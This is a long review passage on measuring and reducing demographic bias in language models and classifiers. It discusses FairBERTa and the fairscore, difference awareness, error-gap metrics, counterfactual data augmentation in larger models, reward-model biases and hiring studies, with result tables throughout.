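Hate speech is the exception that Qian and colleagues discuss most. Some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover attacks based on any legally protected characteristic. Under the narrower definitions, a hateful post about women may stop being hate speech when the perturber makes it about men. A good classifier would then change its answer, and the fairscore, which the team says is "based on equality, not equity", would count that as bias. Fairtuning would do more harm, because it would train the classifier on the rewritten post with the old label.

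Under the broader definition, an attack on men for being men is also hate speech, so the label should stay the same after the swap. An unchanged prediction can therefore be correct for this task, but developers have to choose a definition before they can tell whether a changed prediction is a mistake.

The team also cites evidence that counterfactual training can backfire. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech, with and without counterfactual examples. They tested the classifiers on tweets containing gender or identity words, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases that includes harmless sentences a classifier might wrongly flag. The table shows the results for BERT.

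| Task and test set | Harmless texts flagged, ordinary training | Harmless texts flagged, counterfactual training | Harmful texts missed, ordinary training | Harmful texts missed, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

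In three of the four rows, counterfactual training led BERT to flag more harmless texts. This could silence people a filter should protect, such as women describing the sexism they have experienced. But BERT also missed far fewer harmful texts, so part of the change is that it became more likely to flag any text. In the fourth row, hate speech on HateCheck, both kinds of error fell. Sen and colleagues found that the improved cases included friendly sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims".

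These results are weak evidence about fairtuning because they used a different kind of counterfactual. People had edited each text just enough to reverse its label, for example by changing the gendered words in a sexist tweet until it was no longer sexist. A model trained on such pairs learns that gendered words help determine the label. Fairtuning changes these words but keeps the label, so the model learns that they don't affect it. The main danger of fairtuning in this task is that it creates wrong labels when hate speech is defined narrowly.

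### Difference awareness

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection. It argues that fairness research has come to treat any difference between groups as unfair, although some differences are matters of fact or law and others may be morally justified. For example, the United States military draft applies to men but not women. An entailment classifier that gave the same answer about whether a young man and a young woman could be drafted would be wrong about at least one of them.

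They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They attribute this partly to convenience, since researchers can easily swap one group for another and check whether the output changes, without having to think about history or context. The fairscore is the same kind of test.

Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are descriptive, with answers based on facts. One question asks which of two religious groups a synagogue may favour when hiring a director. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on stated values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. In each benchmark, the right answer distinguishes between the groups for half of the questions and treats them alike for the other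 half.

Let $A$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between the groups, and $W$ the number on which it distinguishes when it should treat them alike. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

A model with $A = 600$ and $W = 200$ scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing scores about a third on both. A model that always says the groups are the same scores 0 for difference awareness, although it would get full marks on a test of invariance.

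The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Prompts to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. With these prompts, some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

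Fairtuning might have a similar side effect. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens all demographic associations in the data, not just harmful stereotypes. They chose this approach because people disagree about which associations are harmful, and they suggest more targeted methods as future work.

However, Wang and colleagues tested prompts on chatbots, not classifiers trained on rewritten text, and they designed their questions to be about group differences. Few GLUE examples are about such differences, and an expert who checked the rewritten examples agreed with most of the original labels. Half of the questions in the new suite also reward treating groups alike. The objection therefore applies to invariance as a general definition of fairness, but not to the restaurant example. Some of the normative benchmarks are also contestable. One assumes that more effort should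 be made to recruit underrepresented groups into an occupation, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose only the benchmarks whose values they share.

### Who bears the errors?

The fairscore counts changed answers without recording whom they hurt. Another way to measure fairness is to compare error rates between groups. If $Y$ is the correct label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction and $G$ the group, a classifier satisfies equality of opportunity when

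$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a,\ Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b,\ Y=1).$$

In hiring, this means qualified women are as likely to pass as qualified men. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires unqualified applicants from both groups to have the same chance of passing.

These measures can disagree completely with the fairscore. Imagine two classifiers that screen applications from 100 men and 100 women, all of them qualified. (The numbers are invented.)

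| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men who pass | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Qualified women who pass | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 0 points |
| Answers that change when the applicant's gender changes | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Fairscore (lower is better) | 0% | 10% |

Classifier A ignores names and pronouns but marks applicants down for career breaks, which are more common in the women's applications. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the career break in place, so the answer stays the same. Its fairscore is perfect, yet it rejects three times as many qualified women as men. Classifier B's decisions change erratically with unfamiliar names. For each sex, the swap turns five passes into fails and five fails into passes, so neither group does worse overall.

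Fairtuning wouldn't help classifier A much either, because career breaks would predict rejection just as well as before. The biography experiment by Steed and colleagues shows that this kind of bias occurs in practice. Those biographies no longer contained pronouns, so a test that only swapped pronouns would have left them unchanged.

Error gaps have weaknesses too. Computing them requires correct labels and a record of which group each text concerns, and GLUE has no such record. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, had to label 10,000 tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither before they could compare error rates in hate-speech detection. A gap may also arise because one group's texts are harder to classify, whereas a swap changes little besides the demographic words. Evaluators must also decide which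 errors matter, since in hate-speech detection false alarms can censor a group and missed cases leave it exposed to abuse.

A fairscore estimates how much a classifier depends on explicit references to gender, race and age, while an error gap measures how well it serves each group. Qian and colleagues report only the fairscore for their fine-tuned classifiers, so their results don't show how well those classifiers serve each group.

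### FairBERTa's scores on other tests

The team also tested the pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, with three older measures of bias. These are called intrinsic, while the fairscore and error gaps are extrinsic because they measure behaviour in a task. HolisticBias puts many demographic descriptions into template sentences and counts the pairs of descriptions to which the model assigns significantly different likelihoods. CrowS-Pairs and SEAT (used together with WEAT, its original version for single words) also appear in the debiasing studies above.

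Each cell gives RoBERTa's score and then FairBERTa's, in per cent.

| Test | 16 GB of pretraining text | 160 GB of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (lower is better) | 36.1 → 19.9 | 40.6 → 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race (lower is better) | 27.3 → 23.8 | 28.4 → 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age (lower is better) | 42.9 → 38.9 | 36.4 → 41.7 |
| WEAT/SEAT, significant tests (lower is better) | 53.5 → 40.0 | 60.0 → 36.7 |
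| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50 is ideal) | 52.3 → 51.9 | 55.0 → 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50 is ideal) | 55.0 → 55.0 | 53.9 → 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age (50 is ideal) | 50.6 → 63.2 | 66.7 → 63.2 |

FairBERTa did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. It did better on gender in both tests at both sizes. For the larger models, HolisticBias shows a small improvement on race and a decline on age, while CrowS-Pairs shows the reverse.

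Some of the disagreement may be noise. CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs of sentences about gender, 516 about race and only 87 about age. For the larger models, the improvement on age comes from three pairs and the decline on race from 19. Qian and colleagues point to known flaws in the data and suggest that age is harder because writers express it in so many ways, from "I am a child" to "I was born 25 years ago", which requires arithmetic.

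### Does bias in the pretrained model predict bias in the task?

If intrinsic scores predicted how fine-tuned classifiers behave, FairBERTa's better scores would suggest that classifiers built on it are fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested for such a link in word embeddings, an older technology. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them for coreference resolution and hate-speech detection, and compared WEAT scores with the systems' error gaps. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no general correlation. The clearest link was in coreference with one of the two embedding methods. In English hate-speech detection, WEAT scores correlated positively with recall gaps when the embeddings were altered one way and negatively when they were altered the other way.

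Steed and colleagues did find a correlation in RoBERTa, of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. But they attribute most of it to the fine-tuning data, which contain many of the same cultural biases as the pretraining text. When they fine-tuned a model from random weights instead, the pattern of bias across occupations was much the same (a correlation of 0.93). The lasting benefits reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* suggest, however, that reducing bias before fine-tuning can reduce it afterwards.

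Later work suggests that part of the disagreement comes from mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the word-embedding experiments, taking the words for the intrinsic test from the task data. Correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even in coreference, a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) remained when the WEAT score was 0. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with task bias stopped doing so when computed on a different dataset.

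This helps to explain a result in *Bias after Prompting*, by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025). They gave larger language models the WinoBias sentences about people in stereotyped occupations, and measured how much more often a model picked each occupation when the pronoun was male, with and without a task prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model. However, a high correlation is to be expected, because they used the same sentences and measure both times, and prompting doesn't change a model's weights.

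A high correlation also doesn't mean that the bias stays equally large. In sentences where the pronoun is grammatically ambiguous, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 46 per cent both without a prompt and with one containing a few worked examples. In sentences with only one correct reading, it fell from 28 to 6 per cent with the examples. The stereotype affected the model's answers mostly when the text contained few other clues to the pronoun's meaning.

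Abdullah X got a result that fits this pattern, using eight recent models and Chilean surnames that suggest social class. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 percentage points more probability on high-status schools and universities for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models scored applicants with identical evidence of merit, the surname made almost no difference. Across the models, the correlation between the strength of these associations and bias in decisions was 0.20, which is not statistically significant. With only eight models, and so little bias in the decisions, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship.

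Changing a model's associations and observing the effect is a more direct test than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to assign about equal probability to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They used the models to classify people's records in datasets on credit, employment and income. Group fairness improved in most settings, with no significant loss in predictive performance. This conflicts with the findings of Steed and colleagues, perhaps because the associations that Arzaghi and colleagues changed were so closely related to the decisions they tested.

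This mixed evidence suggests that intrinsic bias matters most when the test closely matches the task and the text leaves the answer open. FairBERTa's intrinsic bias scores are too general to show how a classifier built on it would treat people. Its lower fairscores after ordinary fine-tuning are more relevant, despite the limits already described.

### Are explanations equally good for men and women?

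FairBERTa also appears in an independent study of a different kind of unfairness. Developers often use a separate program to explain a classifier's decision by estimating which words influenced it. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) asked whether these explanations are equally good for texts about men and women. If they are worse for men, for example, a doctor who relies on them may be slower to notice a wrong diagnosis in a male patient.

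They tested six explanation methods on five models, using seven measures of quality. One measure removes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. The drop should be large if the explanation is accurate. Two of the tasks were to identify the gender in a sentence, one was to recognise stereotypes, and one was to predict from short written records whether defendants would reoffend (the COMPAS dataset).

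Of the 5,040 combinations they tested, 72 per cent had a statistically significant difference between the genders. The table gives the percentages for three of the models, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | BERT | FairBERTa | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of anyone in the sentence | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Gender of the subject | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Stereotypes | 45% | 33% | 50% |
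| COMPAS | 68% | 48% | 29% |

The disparity was smaller for FairBERTa than for BERT on three of the four tasks, most clearly on COMPAS, but much of it remained. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that unbiased pretraining might help on COMPAS. Their accuracy check showed that RoBERTa-large gave every defendant the same answer, so its even lower disparity of 29 per cent is not evidence of fairer treatment.

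The team didn't test the base-size RoBERTa, which has the same design as FairBERTa, so FairBERTa's difference from BERT could come from RoBERTa's design or training instead of the rewriting. FairBERTa's developers pretrained it from scratch on text with changes in several directions, including from man to woman, but the team wrongly describes it as a version of BERT fine-tuned on text with gendered words made non-binary.

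Rewriting the training data may not solve this problem. When the team trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences, more than 80 per cent of the results still differed significantly by gender. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the disparity.

### Which people the categories leave out

A fairscore can detect bias only on attributes that the perturber can change. PANDA covers gender, race and age, so a classifier that penalises people for their religion, disability or sexuality could still get a perfect score. So could a classifier that reacts to social class, which the Chilean surnames suggest to people who know Chile but probably to few others.

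The categories within the three axes come from one country and fit some people badly. For example, the US census categories have no separate Arab group to change names to or from, so a classifier that treats Arab names worse than other names could go unnoticed.

The shared label for "non-binary" and "underspecified" causes a different problem. In "every teacher loves their students", the writer may know that the teachers are non-binary, may not know their genders, or may consider gender irrelevant. If a classifier changes its answer when "she" becomes "they", the fairscore can't show whether the cause was a reference to a non-binary person or missing information about gender. The wording sometimes reduces the ambiguity. In one PANDA rewrite, someone presses a dagger "against their throat", and the singular "throat" shows that "their" refers to one person. Qian and colleagues haven't counted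 how many of the rewrites remain ambiguous.

The perturber also changes one attribute of one person at a time. Some words convey two attributes, as "grandmother" does with gender and age, but most texts never state a person's full identity. To test how a classifier treats older Black women, for example, researchers would usually have to add information to the original text. The team left this for later work because an added description can sound unnatural or imply something new.

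All of this applies only to English. Extending the method to Italian or Arabic would require new data, because gender affects the endings of other words in those languages. The workers who rewrote the text were disproportionately white and more often women than men. The team worried that people might write worse rewrites for groups they didn't belong to. They noticed few such problems but didn't check systematically.

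These gaps are one reason the team warns about fairwashing. They worry in particular that the names they chose, "FairBERTa" and "fairscore", may encourage people to call a model fair once it does well on the test. They ask readers not to draw that conclusion, and they claim only that their models appear fairer than earlier ones.

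## Does the approach work on larger generative models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of fairtuning on a model with billions of parameters. The most similar experiments train such models on counterfactual text in other ways. Most report lower bias scores, but the improvement ranges from almost nothing to closing nearly the whole gap, and there is little evidence on accuracy.

### What changes when a model writes text

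Fairtuning would work in much the same way on a generative model trained as a classifier. For example, someone could run the perturber over a set of reviews, keep the original labels, and train Llama on the rewritten reviews to answer "positive" or "negative". But most people use generative models by prompting them with an instruction, and the model replies in free text without having been trained for that particular task. There is then no task dataset to rewrite, and often no label to keep fixed.

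Counting changed outputs, as the fairscore does, would reveal little about bias in larger generative models. If a man and a woman ask for the same savings advice, two good replies may have no sentences in common. Text generation is also partly random, so even the same prompt can produce different replies.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore define invariance by content. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, let $Y$ be the reply, and let $H(Y)$ stand for its recommendations, assumptions and tone. For every possible content $h$, they require

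$$p(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y) = h \mid x').$$

The wording and pronouns may differ as long as the same advice is about equally likely. No program can compute $H$ for arbitrary text, so training compares scores from another model instead.

Many researchers also train large models differently, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two thin matrices at rank 8 contain about 66,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

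### LLaMA and PANDA

The first attempt, now mainly of historical interest, was *A Trip Towards Fairness* (2023), in which Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues used PANDA to debias three families of open models, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They trained on PANDA's human rewrites rather than the perturber's output. They used LoRA to change less than 0.5 per cent of each model's weights, and trained the models only to predict the next word, without task labels. The experiment is therefore closer to a small-scale FairBERTa than to fairtuning.

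They measured bias with StereoSet and then tested the models on eight GLUE tasks. The table shows the largest model they debiased in each family. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | OPT-6.7B | BLOOM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet bias (50 is ideal) | 65.66 → 65.10 | 66.83 → 64.50 | 62.79 → 62.23 |
| CoLA | 66.15 → 69.23 | 56.72 → 56.94 | 51.16 → 50.81 |
| SST-2 | 82.45 → 82.22 | 56.27 → 57.03 | 86.94 → 85.37 |
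| QQP | 68.41 → 67.95 | 57.23 → 57.78 | 60.46 → 59.67 |
| RTE | 76.53 → 75.95 | 70.11 → 69.97 | 65.19 → 63.98 |
| QNLI | 62.43 → 62.54 | 54.41 → 54.92 | 84.13 → 83.52 |
| MNLI | 55.63 → 58.43 | 87.13 → 86.97 | 42.23 → 40.28 |
| MRPC | 68.37 → 69.45 | 89.32 → 90.17 | 87.18 → 85.33 |
| WNLI | 33.80 → 32.98 | 57.38 → 57.13 | 55.16 → 54.26 |
| Average change on GLUE | +0.62 | +0.29 | −1.15 |

The bias scores hardly changed. The paper's headline improvement of 4.12 points, for OPT, uses a normalised score that doubles every change. One likely reason for the small effect is that PANDA doesn't push a model in any particular direction. Its workers changed men into women as well as women into men, so some rewrites must have made a sentence more stereotypical. Ranaldi and colleagues nevertheless call the rewrites anti-stereotypical, giving the example of "women like shopping" becoming "men like shopping".

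LLaMA's average GLUE score went up, and its largest loss was 0.82 points on WNLI, a task too small for that difference to mean much. However, these scores are a poor test of whether debiasing does damage, because the models weren't doing the tasks well to begin with. BERT, which is about sixty times smaller than LLaMA-7B, scores above 90 on both SST-2 and QNLI after ordinary fine-tuning. OPT's 54 on QNLI is close to guessing, which makes its 87 on MNLI hard to explain, since MNLI has three possible answers instead of two.

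LLaMA's biggest gain, on CoLA, is doubtful too. The paper labels the score a Matthews correlation, but it looks like accuracy. About 69 per cent of CoLA's validation sentences are acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" would get almost exactly the debiased model's score.

BLOOM did better than guessing on SST-2 and QNLI, but debiasing lowered its accuracy on all eight tasks. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 3.1 points on average. Debiasing left BLOOM's bias almost unchanged, and the StereoSet score got slightly worse for four of its five sizes. Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that debiasing doesn't reduce task performance, but their results support this only for LLaMA and OPT.

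LLaMA also shows one sign of damage. Its perplexity on the StereoSet sentences rose from 153 to 244, meaning it became much worse at predicting ordinary text, although it still rated meaningful sentences as more likely than meaningless ones about 91 per cent of the time.

### Counterfactuals from StereoSet

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger reductions in bias with CDA on newer models. CDA was only a baseline for the paper's own method, BiasUnlearn, which makes stereotyped sentences less likely while training the model to keep anti-stereotyped ones.

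They wanted to cover several kinds of bias at once, so they used ready-made anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet as counterfactuals. A typical StereoSet pair describes a grandfather as "sexist" in one version and "openminded" in the other. Fairtuning's perturber instead keeps the description and changes the person's demographics.

| Model | Bias, before → after CDA (50 is ideal) | Language score, before → after CDA | Combined score, CDA | Combined score, BiasUnlearn |
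|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.74 → 54.27 | 92.21 → 95.19 | 87.05 | 90.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 → 52.58 | 92.49 → 96.04 | 91.09 | 91.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.19 → 47.56 | 92.26 → 93.95 | 91.67 | 91.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.69 → 55.18 | 94.08 → 98.40 | 85.85 | 89.09 |

On the combined score, CDA came second of five methods on three models and first on GPT-2 Large, by a hundredth of a point. (For the two larger models, the printed combined scores don't follow from the other columns. Recalculating them moves CDA by about two points but leaves it second.)

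These results make CDA look better than it is because Liu and colleagues trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another. This probably also raised the language scores. Liu and colleagues regard such increases as overfitting, since debiasing shouldn't teach a model anything new about language. When Parihar and colleagues trained GPT-2 on gender-swapped news commentary instead, its language score fell by about eight points.

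CrowS-Pairs, which has different sentences, gives a better idea of what the models learned. Mistral's gender score improved from 62.98 to 58.78, but its religion score got worse, from 69.52 to 71.43. Llama's gender score fell from 60.31 to 40.08, about as far below 50 as it had been above. One would expect this over-correction from training only on anti-stereotypical sentences. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Its StereoSet score then rarely fell below 50, but this training reduced bias less than BiasUnlearn did.

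The effect of CDA on accuracy remains unknown, because Liu and colleagues ran GLUE tasks only on models debiased with BiasUnlearn. Those models mostly stayed within 0.02 of their original F1 scores, on samples of 200 examples per task.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* also reports GLUE results only for its smaller models, BERT and GPT-2. Parihar and colleagues debiased their largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, with gender-swapped text and found that its StereoSet bias fell for about 25 passes over the data before levelling off.

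### Preference models

Chatbot developers often train a second network, called a preference model or reward model, to score replies as human judges would. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Preference data do have a label, namely which of two replies people preferred, and a counterfactual could preserve it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this label to correct five non-demographic biases: excessive length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each bias, they took training pairs in which neither reply showed it and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to add it. To add jargon, for example, GPT-4o might rewrite a statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure so that it mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reply that people had originally chosen remained the preferred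 one.

To test the result, they compared the models' choices with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with people on 39.4 per cent of pairs before the extra training and 32.5 per cent afterwards. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, and for flattery, from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The original models had not favoured either of these more than people did, so any correction would overshoot. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

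This result is encouraging because it shows that counterfactual data can change what a reward model responds to without making the model worse overall. But it isn't evidence that fairtuning would work. The new pairs teach the model that jargon makes a reply worse, while fairtuning is supposed to teach a model that gender makes no difference. A direct demographic equivalent of these pairs would teach the model to score replies lower for mentioning women.

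Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied demographic bias in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They took two identical replies and put "I am a woman." in front of one and "I am a man." in front of the other. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal advice forum scored the "I am a woman." copy higher about 90 per cent of the time. With two different replies, the model's accuracy was usually 79 per cent, but it fell by 9 points when the better reply began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." The team reports that augmenting the training data reduced the bias.

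### Training on pairs of prompts

The closest current work to fairtuning comes from Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. A language model then sorted the pairs by whether the two people should get the same answer. In 1,737 pairs they should, as with cooking instructions. In 379 the answers should differ, as when somebody asks for notable female or male filmmakers. For the rest, either approach was acceptable.

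They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on prompts that mention no people. They then used reinforcement learning on the pairs that call for equal treatment. For each prompt, the model writes 16 replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and more biased, partly because of the reward model. The reward model gave replies a small bonus under the prompt for which Qwen had written them, which encourages a model to tailor its advice to gender or race. It also often gave an identical reply a higher score when the prompt mentioned a man (74 per cent of the time) or a white person (69 per cent), but a constant advantage of this kind does no harm, because the training compares replies only with others to the same prompt.

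The most successful remedy adds a penalty to the training. Let $y$ and $y'$ be replies to the prompts $x$ and $x'$, let $r$ be the reward model's score, and let $\tau$ be a program that swaps gender or race words in a reply. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Suppose $x$ mentions a woman and $x'$ a man. The first term takes the replies to $x'$, rewrites them to refer to a woman, and compares their scores under $x$ with those of the original replies to $x$. If the rewritten replies score higher, the prompt about the woman has been getting worse answers. Fairtuning has no such term because it changes only the data.

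All the remedies slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. They reached about the same reward as ordinary reinforcement learning on 725 held-out prompts. None of those prompts mention people, so the result can't show whether the remedies made answers about people worse. Kaneko and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem with GLUE averages.

The experiment also shows why yes-or-no tests aren't enough for generative models. One remedy, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts, worked well when the model had to choose between fixed answers but much worse when it wrote free text. When a user asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the model described a general management job, but for a female executive it described a job centred on gender equity.

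Three language models judged the free-text replies. Each was given one reply at a time and had to infer whether the other person would have received a different one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair (0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the methods deserve little weight.

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture that included prompts where the answer should depend on the person. The best remedy still improved the free-text replies. But when the model had to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups was as large as with ordinary training. The model also answered fewer questions correctly when the two groups really differed. This partly supports the worry that training for invariance makes a model ignore differences that should affect its answers.

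### Hiring decisions

Several recent studies swap demographic details in job applications, but none of them fine-tunes a model on the swapped versions. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) adds a demographic label, or a name that suggests one, to a CV, changes nothing else and scores the CV again. It also tests whether models can identify applicants who suit a job, but on a different dataset, because the CVs in the fairness test have no correct answers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce hiring bias with two kinds of prompt.

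Prompts may be a fragile solution. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks instead found the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them each time the model ran. This kept bias below 2.5 per cent in every test and largely preserved performance, without any counterfactual fine-tuning.

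The timing of debiasing may matter too. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that demographic details have small effects on pretrained models and far larger ones after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. A developer who debiased only the pretrained model might therefore see new biases after instruction tuning.

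One way around this is to store the debiasing in a separate set of LoRA weights and add them to the finished model. Using BiasUnlearn, Liu and colleagues trained such weights on the pretrained Llama-3-8B and added them to the instruction-tuned version, whose StereoSet bias fell from 66.04 to 50.75. They didn't try it with CDA.
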